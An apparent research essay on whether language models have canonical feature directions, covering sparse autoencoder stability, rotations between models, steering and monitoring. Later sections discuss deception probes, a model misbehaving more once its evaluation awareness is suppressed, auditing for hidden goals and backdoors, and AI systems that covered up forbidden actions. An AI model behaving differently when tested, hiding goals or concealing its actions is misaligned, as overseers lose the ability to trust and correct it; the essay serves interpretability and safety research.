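Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a much larger causal difference between directions. It introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how a small change to the stream at one layer affects the words the model will produce, now or later. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the final layer's stream with respect to the stream at this layer, averaged over token positions and a thousand prompts. Each row of UJ, where U is the unembedding, is the direction for one token in the vocabulary. Since there are more tokens than dimensions, these *lens vectors* form an overcomplete dictionary.

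In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They swapped the activation's coordinates along the lens vectors for soccer and rugby and left everything perpendicular to those two vectors unchanged. The model then named rugby.

To test whether the lens vectors are special, they also built an ordinary vector for each concept. They took the model's activation when it was asked to talk about the concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors, which contained only 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately, scaled to the same size.

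They repeated the comparison on questions with an unstated middle step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Here they split the vector for the middle concept using 25 lens vectors.

| What the researchers swapped | Named the new item | Gave the new answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lens vectors for the two words | 88% | 60% |
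| The lens part of the concept vectors | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A swap in the naming task counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. For the questions, the new answer had to be the most likely output. The last row suggests that the remainder had most of its effect by causing later layers to write the concept back along the lens vectors.

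The naming result partly follows from the method, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words. The result for questions is stronger evidence, since the model never outputs "spider". Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the lens vector for "spider" was probably not just encoding the answer "8".

These experiments cast doubt on judging a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations. Over 90% of a concept vector's variance lay outside the part that mattered most for reporting the concept, and an SAE's reconstruction score depends mostly on that 90%.

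They are less informative about single directions, because the lens part is itself a mixture of up to 25 lens vectors. The comparison is therefore between two parts of a representation, not between a pure direction and its mixtures. The candidate directions also come from the vocabulary, so they exclude concepts that take more than one token to name.

The rest of the activation also affects the output. When the researchers swapped Spanish for French in part of the activation after a Spanish passage, the model reported that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Different computations seem to read the same information along different directions, much as in the thought experiment about animals and their attributes. A set of directions may therefore be privileged for only some of the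 downstream computation.

### What would settle the matter

Most of these experiments compare plausible feature directions with random ones or with leftovers. Claim 2 concerns a harder comparison, between two dictionaries that both describe the activations well. Natural first tests would compare the two dictionaries for GPT-2's name task, or a transcoder's latents with the neurons they combine.

A decisive experiment would measure the exponent for both dictionaries at many starting activations, with both signs of every direction, and then rotate each dictionary gradually towards the other. Claim 2 would be hard to defend for that layer if three things happened:

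- One dictionary had clearly higher exponents almost everywhere.
- Its exponents fell as its directions turned towards the other dictionary.
- Edits along its directions changed the model's behaviour on new inputs in the way their descriptions predicted.

The last condition matters because p measures how much the later layers change, not whether they change in the right way. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from claims that a feature is present in the activations to claims that it explains the computation. A claim near the top of the scale needs an intervention with a measured effect on behaviour.

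It would favour the sceptics if the two dictionaries did equally well, or if which one did better depended on the starting activation or the later layer measured. Showing that a network privileges more feature directions than it has dimensions would require more than d directions from the better dictionary to pass the test. For Gemma-2-9B that means thousands, whereas the 2026 study tried a few dozen of each kind.

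## What retraining shows: rotated models and changing dictionaries

If training singles out certain directions, running it again should produce the same directions. Retraining the network from a new random seed tests this for the network's coordinates, and retraining only the dictionary, on activations from the same network, tests it for the dictionary's feature directions.

### Aligning two networks

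Every network can have privileged directions, but those directions can differ between networks. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that networks cannot undo an arbitrary rotation of their hidden units, so the axes of those units matter. But networks trained from different random starting weights did not converge to the same axes, even when the networks were wide. Their axes were more similar when the networks shared a few frozen early layers.

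McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, asks the same question about the residual stream. When two models process the same text, let aᵢ and bᵢ be their activations for token i, each with its model's average subtracted. The *orthogonal Procrustes fit* is the rotation or reflection R that minimises the sum of |Rbᵢ − aᵢ|² over all tokens. The exact solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the sum of the matrices aᵢbᵢᵀ. If the second model were a rotated copy of the first and its activations spanned the whole space, the fit would recover the rotation exactly. R can't stretch or shear the activations, so any difference between the models beyond a rotation or reflection remains as error.

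McCann applied this to nine public versions of Pythia-70m, which differ in their random seeds and have a stream of width 512. An SAE trained on one version failed on the others, and in most layers its explained variance was negative, meaning it did worse than always guessing the average activation. After the fitted rotation, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. In a tiny two-layer transformer that checks brackets, it rose to between 0.976 and 0.990.

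Those scores are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. In the bracket model, the SAE also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Matching the covariance is therefore nearly enough for a good score, but a covariance matrix doesn't determine the feature directions.

A stricter test is whether a latent fires on the same tokens in both models. On Pythia, the average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation, and between 15% and 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation removes a large part of the mismatch, but many latents still behave differently. McCann also failed to align the weights of the bracket models, which suggests that independently trained models are not just rotated copies of each other.

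For steering vectors, the evidence is indirect. When McCann added vectors built for one Pythia model to another without rotating them, they changed the second model's output 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the first model's. McCann predicts, but has not shown, that a rotation would fix this (*Features of SAEs are universal*, 2026, a summary posted on an online forum). According to the summary, nobody has tested the account on models with 10 billion parameters or more, and it would be refuted if the rotation didn't improve SAE transfer between a pair of such models. That test is lenient, because R is fitted to bring the two sets of activations together.

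### Random rotations and Adam's coordinates

McCann most wants others to check the claim that the fitted rotations are uniformly random. This claim seems to conflict with the outliers that Adam produces in certain stored coordinates. Adam works the same way whatever the order and signs of the coordinates, so if training tied every feature to an axis, two models should differ only in the order of their coordinates and some of the signs.

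The closest reordering was 29.6 from R, compared with 32.0 when the coordinates were left unchanged. McCann attributes the difference to choosing the best of many reorderings. If the models differed by a reordering with half the signs flipped, the distance would be 23 or less, so most coordinates do not recur in any order.

The two other checks say less. The first uses the identity

|R − I|² = 2d − 2·trace(R)

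A distance of √(2d) = 32 from the identity matrix I therefore requires only that the trace of R be near zero, which is true of any reordering that moves every coordinate. In the second check, the eigenvalues of R were spread evenly around the unit circle. This is true of a random rotation, but also of a reordering that moves all the coordinates in one long cycle.

None of these checks would detect a few shared outlier coordinates. If ten coordinates matched perfectly and the rest were random, the distance to the closest reordering would fall by only about 0.3. Most of the stream could therefore differ by a random rotation between runs while Adam still produces a few outlier coordinates in each. The fit may also exaggerate how random R is, because it constrains R only weakly in directions where activations hardly vary, so noise determines R there. A more direct test would check whether R maps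 one model's outlier coordinates to the other's.

### Why decoder similarity can mislead

Researchers often compare the SAEs of two models by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns. McCann did this for separately trained SAEs on the Pythia models and found an average similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers, even though the models' activations differed by a large rotation. McCann's explanation is that the decoders are similar but the encoders read from a rotated frame.

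That can't be the full explanation, because rotating the stream also rotates the directions along which features enter it. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 4,096 others has a similarity of only about 0.16. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) took two SAEs for the same Pythia-70m model and randomly rotated one of the dictionaries, after which no latent had a match above 0.7.

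One possible explanation is that McCann's SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoder columns barely moved. An average similarity of 0.92 would then mean that a typical column stayed within about 16 degrees of its starting direction. Training the SAEs from different seeds would test this. In any case, the score compares numbers from two unrelated coordinate systems, so it means little until the rotation is removed.

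### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Two SAEs trained on the same network's activations share its coordinates, so they can be compared without first undoing a rotation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. For one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, 30% were. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others.

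Other groups found more agreement. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size as a check on their stitching experiments. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears in the other runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of them and unstable if it does so in at most 5%.

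| Study | Model and number of latents | Condition for a match | Latents that match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, SAEs of equal size | Decoder similarity above 0.7 | 94% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 8,192 | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 in 95% of other runs | 52% |
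| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Same | 30% |

The studies differ in their SAEs as well as their conditions for a match. Leask's group trained with an L1 penalty, which generally gave more agreement than TopK in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that, at about 60 active latents per token, 81% of latents were stable with L1 and 52% with TopK. But the L1 version explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

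The ranking isn't settled. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that Song and colleagues (2025) found TopK more consistent in the settings they tested. Latents that never fire may explain part of the disagreement.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun et al., 2024) reports that training gave similar results with two different seeds for each objective, although changing the seed also changed the training data.

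Wider dictionaries and more active latents lower the agreement. Longer training raises it, but about 8% of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Two latents could point the same way but fire on different tokens. Lim and colleagues checked this and found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched latents, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

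In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) applied a harder test to two image models. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer, separately removed the contribution of its match in another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the layer, the model and the SAE's width. None passed when the second SAE had a random decoder or when Li shuffled the matches.

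These results count against the strongest version of claim 2. If every rotation of a dictionary were as good as the original, we would not expect SAEs trained from different seeds to learn so many of the same directions. The agreement also depends on what the network has learned, since the stable share collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

Directions that recur across seeds could still be the wrong ones. In the absorption example, every seed could lead to the dictionary that the L1 penalty favours, even if the network reads "starts with S" and "short" separately.

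### Agreement inherited from the starting point

Song and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should prioritize consistent features, because claims about a network's circuits are doubtful if the features they rely on change with the random seed. However, consistency is an easy target to reach by accident.

In *archetypal* SAEs, each decoder column has to be a weighted average of representative data points. Earlier work had reported that these SAEs agree well between runs, but every run had started from the same decoder, so the dictionaries were identical before training. When Brzozowski and Chung gave each run its own random decoder, the archetypal SAEs moved towards each other about half as fast as ordinary TopK SAEs. Ordinary SAEs also agreed better than archetypal ones when both kinds shared a starting decoder.

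They therefore distinguish *stability*, which is agreement between runs at the end of training, from *stabilization*, in which runs start apart and converge. Only stabilization shows that the data made the runs converge. Ordinary TopK SAEs do stabilize, since the distance between dictionaries from different runs fell steadily during training.

A shared starting point can also mislead people who use published SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this influenced a study that successfully matched features between adjacent layers of the Gemma 2 models.

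Brzozowski and Chung identify a second source of false agreement. If activations lie far from the origin, the directions from the origin to any two of them are similar. For one layer of Pythia-160m, the average similarity between the centres of clusters of activations was 0.36, and it fell to almost zero once they subtracted the mean activation.

### Subspaces that recur when directions do not

Unstable latents may still have something in common between runs. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, they tended to fire rarely and to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them did less harm than removing stable latents, even at four times the number. Their directions also filled less of the stream's 768 dimensions, about 450 to 500 by effective rank, compared with about 620 for the stable latents. The main directions of this subspace in one run described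 the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as their own.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different choices of axes within a shared subspace. To test whether this could happen, they built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The SAEs also found a similar subspace across seeds for the 20 features in the plane, but each latent in that subspace reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

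Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer a related explanation that applies to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour or temperature. When each of an SAE's latents covers one patch of such a concept's curved surface, the surface can be divided into patches in many equally good ways, so two runs can share no directions and still both describe it correctly.

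The evidence for these accounts in real models is incomplete. A 450-dimensional subspace rules out little, and two SAEs trained on the same activations may share one just because both concentrate on high-variance directions. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises from a choice of axes.

Li's image models provide some evidence against a simple version of their account. If two SAEs merely used different axes for the same subspace, a weighted sum of one SAE's latents might reproduce the effect of a latent in the other. Li fitted such sums for the 544 to 2,048 latents in each setting that had no close match, and at most 11 passed. This doesn't rule out different choices of patches, because each latent has its own threshold, which a weighted sum can't move.

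### Claim 2 or the training method?

When a rotation removes a mismatch between two networks, the mismatch was only in their coordinates. It fits claim 1 and is not evidence against canonical features. A mismatch between two dictionaries for identical activations is harder to interpret. Either the network and its data don't determine the feature directions (claim 2), or they do and the SAEs failed to find those directions.

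Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs don't uncover a universal set of features, but they attribute the disagreement between SAEs to the many local optima of the training objective. If they are right, the method is at least partly responsible. The artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues is a clear example. The 20 features in the plane had definite directions, and the researchers partly recovered them by grouping inputs on which only one unstable latent was active, so the data contained information that the SAEs hadn't used.

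Planting known features in a language model's activations would extend this check to real networks. A researcher could choose a few hundred random directions and add them to recorded activations about as often and as strongly as the unstable latents fire. Some of the planted features should share a plane or occur together, since independent ones would be too easy to find. The researcher would then train SAEs from many seeds:

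- If the SAEs failed to agree on the planted directions about as often as on the network's own, the method would be the likelier culprit.
- If every run recovered the planted directions but the runs still disagreed about the rest, claim 2 would gain support for that part of the stream.

A second experiment would check whether one of two disagreeing dictionaries is better. The researcher would keep both dictionaries fixed and replace their encoders with a slower procedure that searches for the sparsest good reconstruction of each activation. If one dictionary then needed clearly fewer latents for the same error, the other SAE's training probably stopped at a worse solution. If they tied, the researcher would next compare their plateau exponents.

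## Which notion of identifiability interpretability needs

Many uses of interpretability don't have to wait for those experiments. A monitor for one named property can work well even if the network has no canonical dictionary, but a complete inventory of what the network represents probably needs one. The degree of identifiability a task requires depends on how much two descriptions of a network can differ without affecting the task.

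### Four targets

A researcher could hope to identify any of the following, from strictest to loosest:

| Target | What may still vary | Evidence that can reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact coordinates | Nothing | The stored weights, and traces of training such as outlier coordinates |
| Directions | Their order and scale, and one rotation shared by the dictionary and the network | Thresholds, sparse activations, perturbation experiments |
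| Subspaces | Also any invertible mixing of the directions inside each subspace | Covariances, agreement between seeds, interventions on whole subspaces |
| Behaviour | Anything inside the network that leaves its outputs unchanged | Tests of inputs and outputs |

The shared rotation matters only when researchers compare networks, because a single set of weights has definite coordinates. If the columns of W_S span a subspace, such as the plane containing the circle of weekdays, then the columns of W_S·A span the same subspace for any invertible matrix A. Identifying subspaces is informative only if they are small, because every dictionary that reconstructs all activations spans the same space overall.

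Shi and colleagues use a different scale, which grades claims by what they assert about a feature:

1. *Representation*: some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activation.
2. *Accessibility*: a stated type of decoder reads the feature's value accurately.
3. *Identification*: a method recovers the feature directions, up to order, sign and scale.
4. *Functional substitution*: replacing activations with their reconstructions preserves the model's behaviour.
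5. *Causal deployment*: intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route.
6. *Mechanistic faithfulness*: an account in terms of features predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to build it.

Only identification is directly about uniqueness, and accessibility doesn't imply identification. If a decoder can read f₁ and f₂ accurately, it can also read f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, so we can't tell from accurate readings which pair the network uses. Identification doesn't imply accessibility either, since independent component analysis (ICA) can identify the directions of more features than can be read from a single activation.

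### Monitoring a named property

A monitor needs accessibility, but its read direction doesn't have to be unique, because different directions can give the same scores on all the relevant inputs. Suppose deceptive text raises h₁, while h₂ is zero throughout the training data. A probe that computes h₁ and one that computes h₁ + h₂ are then equally accurate, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

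The evidence on named properties favours simple supervised probes over dictionaries. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which five supervised methods detected 500 concepts better than SAE latents did. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested conditions where a good dictionary should help, such as scarce data, noisy labels or a change in the type of text. Probes built on SAE latents won on some datasets, but on average they lost to ordinary logistic regression under every condition.

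Finding a feature's direction isn't enough to monitor it. In synthetic data, Bal (2026) found latents whose decoder columns matched a known feature but which never activated when that feature was present.

Uniqueness matters more when a monitor must handle unfamiliar inputs. If fiction increases h₂, the h₁ + h₂ probe will raise false alarms on stories. Even before seeing any fiction, a researcher who knew that the model's later layers use h₁ when producing a lie would have a reason to prefer the h₁ probe. High accuracy doesn't provide that reason, because a probe can track something the model never uses. For example, Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable one-layer networks make the AND of every pair of input features readable even with random weights.

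### Steering

Steering needs a write direction that has the desired effect and tolerable side effects. Let gⱼ be the gradient of behaviour j (the score of a refusal, say) with respect to h. Adding a small multiple αv to the stream changes that behaviour by about

α(gⱼ·v)

Specifying the effects on k behaviours therefore fixes at most k inner products. In a stream of width 4,096, specifying 100 effects on one input leaves at least 3,996 dimensions of v free. Vectors that match on those 100 effects can still differ in their effects under larger pushes, on other inputs, or on behaviours missing from the list.

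Specifying the effect on every readout is a stricter requirement, and it determines v uniquely if the read directions of later layers span the stream. But few applications need that much control.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where an ordinary steering vector was enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. To conclude that recognising tests had helped keep the rate at 0%, we have to assume that subtracting the vector reduced the model's awareness of being tested and didn't cause the misbehaviour in some other way, but not that it was the only vector that would have worked.

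The benchmark results are less impressive. Wu and colleagues rated steered text on fluency, instruction-following and whether it contained the intended concept, then combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 2. Prompting scored 0.894, a fine-tuning method that changes activations along one direction scored 0.543, mean differences scored 0.239 and SAE latents scored 0.165. Stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. This fits Levine's description of activation steering as often brittle and unreliable.

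Part of the SAEs' low score came from choosing the wrong latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected latents using labelled data instead of automated descriptions, SAE steering performed almost as well as a standard fine-tuning method, though still worse than prompting.

In Anthropic's circuits update of May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested whether knowing a latent's connections to later layers also helps. A language model was given three to five latents that respond to similar text and had to pick the one that steers a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it saw only examples of that text and 0.381 when it also saw the connections. So some knowledge of the circuit improves steering, although the test had only ten groups of latents and the ranking was still poor.

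### Explaining a circuit

Circuit explanations depend more on the choice of units, because they describe how one unit affects another. Even a tiny network can have two good explanations. Take one that computes XOR (exactly one input is on) from two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1:

n₁ = ReLU(a + b)

n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = n₁ − 2n₂, where a positive output means "true"

One explanation is that n₁ counts the inputs that are on, n₂ detects whether both are on, and the output subtracts 2 from the count in that case. Another is that the network computes OR along the direction n₁ − n₂ and AND in n₂, then outputs "OR but not AND". Both explanations predict the right output for all four inputs, and both pass intervention tests. For example, if we replace the OR value with its value on another input and hold AND fixed, the output changes exactly as the second explanation predicts. Someone who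 treats neurons as the units will prefer the first explanation, but nothing in the network's behaviour supports that preference.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) enumerated candidate explanations for small networks trained on Boolean functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce one behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms could match one network, and one algorithm could match several subspaces. They leave open whether this lack of uniqueness is a defect. Several explanations can be acceptable if they only have to predict and control the network, but the field needs stricter criteria if understanding requires the one true explanation.

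Some of these rival explanations are compatible. In the XOR example, the two explanations are translations of each other, since OR is the count minus AND. Two different circuits may each reproduce a behaviour because the network performs the same computation twice. Rival explanations are a problem when they fit every test so far but predict different results for an untried intervention. A circuit explanation therefore needs to identify directions, or small subspaces where the network uses them as units, if it claims that a particular variable produces a behaviour. It needs less if it claims only that a group of components is sufficient for the behaviour.

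### Inferring features from weights

An activation dictionary can also mislead us about the connections between features. The direct connection from an earlier write direction w to a later read direction r has strength r·w. In superposition, the directions overlap, so r·w is usually nonzero even if the network doesn't use the connection. In a report they labelled low-confidence, Olah and colleagues (2025) found that intended connections and this interference can be similar in size, so no cutoff separates them.

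*Parameter decomposition* splits the weights instead of the activations. It writes a weight matrix as

A = w₁r₁ᵀ + w₂r₂ᵀ + … + wₙrₙᵀ

where each term, a *rank-one subcomponent*, reads along rᵢ and writes along wᵢ. The terms have to add up to the weights, not to an activation, so a decomposition could include both the animal and the attribute directions from the earlier thought experiment.

Different sets of terms can add up to the same weights. The 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of e₁e₁ᵀ and e₂e₂ᵀ, where e₁ and e₂ are unit vectors along the axes, but any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors works too. To select one set, the method also has to require that each input need only a few terms. For the input (1, 0), removing e₂e₂ᵀ doesn't change the output. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, removing either term changes the output to (0.5, 0.5) or (0.5, −0.5). The method therefore still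 relies on sparsity, but it can judge sparsity by the effect on the network's output.

Bushnaq and colleagues have developed this approach through several versions. In the latest, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), an adversary looks for damaging ways to remove subcomponents. The method gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 on each token. The adversary can scale each subcomponent's weight by any factor between its g and 1, so it can switch off any combination of unimportant subcomponents.

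This should discourage splitting. Suppose the decomposition had separate subcomponents for commas and periods, although the network handles both the same way. On a comma, the adversary could leave the period subcomponent on, which would distort the output if that subcomponent also responded to commas.

The results support this reasoning. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed about 28 million weights of a small language model into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents, of which roughly 6,500 to 7,000 were in use. The number in use hardly changed when they varied the total number of subcomponents from half to four times the original, whereas in transcoders for the same model, the number of active latents grew with the size of the dictionary. Many of the subcomponents in attention layers spanned several heads, so the method's units don't have to match the architecture's own divisions.

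However, a stable number of subcomponents doesn't show that different runs find the same ones. A mechanism may also need several subcomponents, which adds a choice about how to group them. The adversarial requirement isn't fully met either, since after 320 steps of searching, the adversary could still drastically change the output by removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether the method separates intended connections from interference in a network where both are known.

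### Moving a finding to another model

Which notion of identifiability is needed to compare two models depends on how the models are related. If one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, exact coordinates are useful because both models started from the same weights. Shone and Dunlap studied fine-tuned models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors or other unwanted behaviour. They compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to find the neurons responsible.

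Two training runs of the same architecture don't share coordinates, so applying a finding about a direction in one model to the other requires a map between their streams, such as the rotation McCann fitted. The direction must also have a counterpart in the second model, which a good overall fit doesn't guarantee. If the models have different widths, no rotation can map one stream onto the other, but researchers can still compare when features are active and what interventions on them do.

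A non-canonical dictionary can also create false differences between models. A *crosscoder* is a dictionary that can cover the activations of two models, which lets researchers look for features that only one of them has. Shi and colleagues report that later work traced some of these apparently exclusive features to the crosscoder's training objective.

### Listing everything for a safety audit

A safety audit can show that a model has a hidden goal with evidence about one mechanism, but showing that it has none requires a complete list of the model's mechanisms, described accurately enough that a dangerous one wouldn't look harmless.

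Existing dictionaries are far from supporting the negative claim. A dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, about 12 million of them active, and its makers expected it to be orders of magnitude short of the model's full set of features. The missing features may be the ones an auditor most needs. A model might use a feature for sabotage very rarely, and in one of the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the few features that SAEs recovered were almost all among the most frequent.

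Identifying subspaces would help show that a list of features covers all of the activations. But a dangerous property could still be an unnamed combination of directions that each have a harmless description. Even a canonical dictionary wouldn't fully solve this, because a plan can consist of several ordinary features used together.

Positive findings are much easier to obtain. Anthropic gave an auditing agent *natural language autoencoders*, which describe activations in ordinary text, and asked it to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. It found the root cause of the misalignment more effectively than agents with other tools, without needing to identify a unique set of directions. In Shone and Dunlap's experiments, neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviour.

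Behavioural tests alone may be too weak for an audit. Shone and Dunlap studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seem to have suppressed the knowledge instead of removing it. A model that has forgotten an answer and one that still stores it can behave identically on a test. Some other input might reveal the difference, but the auditor would have to find that input.

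### A "deception direction" at every level

Suppose a researcher compares a model's activations during honest and deceptive answers and announces that it has a deception direction. That announcement could rest on any of the following findings:

| Finding | Survives co-rotation? | Survives a change of dictionary? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One stored coordinate is large in deceptive answers | No | Yes |
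| A probe along r detects deceptive answers | Yes | Yes |
| Adding v makes answers more deceptive | Yes | Yes |
| Activations for different kinds of lie vary mainly within one small subspace | Yes | Yes |
| One latent is active only in deceptive answers | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Removing that latent makes the model honest | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The model lies more often when a task is impossible | Yes | Yes |

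Co-rotation rotates r, v and the subspace along with the network. The findings about probes and steering don't depend on a dictionary, so they still hold if the dictionary changes.

A finding about a latent in one dictionary can fail to hold in another, even if both contain the same deception direction. Let deception lie along (1, 0) and fiction along (0, 1), and take an activation h = (1, 1) from a story about a liar. A dictionary with these two directions gives deception a coefficient of 1, and removing that latent changes h to (0, 1). A second dictionary contains (1, 0) and a direction for lying characters, (0.71, 0.71). If it rebuilds h from the lying-characters direction alone, the deception latent is off and removing it leaves h unchanged. The probe r = (1, 0) gives 1 on h whichever dictionary is used.

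The probe and the steering vector show that the model has *a* direction useful for detecting deception and *a* direction useful for causing it. Calling either one *the* deception direction is a stronger claim, which requires showing that detection or steering, whichever is relevant, weakens when the direction is rotated towards those of correlated concepts, such as fiction, with the network held fixed. It also requires showing that fitting on new data recovers the same direction. Claiming that one direction serves both purposes would require evidence for both detection and steering.

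The model may have no single direction for deception. White lies, role-play and deliberate concealment could each have their own direction, and the average difference between honest and deceptive answers would then be a mixture of the three. Researchers might still be able to use that mixture to detect and steer all three fairly well. But a researcher who removed it and concluded that the model could no longer deceive could be badly wrong, because the rest of the subspace spanned by the three directions would remain.

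### How much uniqueness to ask for

Song and colleagues want dictionaries that match across training runs, so that claims about circuits don't depend on the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues also want to find the network's own units, but they look for them in the weights. Cammarata thinks the neurons already provide them.

Some purposes may require identifying only subspaces, which can recur across seeds when individual directions don't. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) question whether the assumptions behind sparse dictionaries are fundamentally valid or merely useful. Nanda and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

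The main question is how well success on current tests predicts success on new inputs. A non-unique description can do very well on current tests but may fail when the inputs change. A canonical description would at least refer to variables that the network itself distinguishes, which gives some reason to expect the finding to carry over, though the network may use those variables differently on unfamiliar inputs.

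Anthropic announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses more on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

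One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Another is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why they did so.

This isn't evidence for claim 2, because both reasons would apply equally if every model had a canonical dictionary that took ten years to find. The shift does suggest that Anthropic thinks some valuable work can be done before a full decomposition is available. That fits monitoring and the investigation of a known incident, since neither requires a complete list of features. But an investigator who says what caused an attack must still rule out other explanations that fit the same activations.
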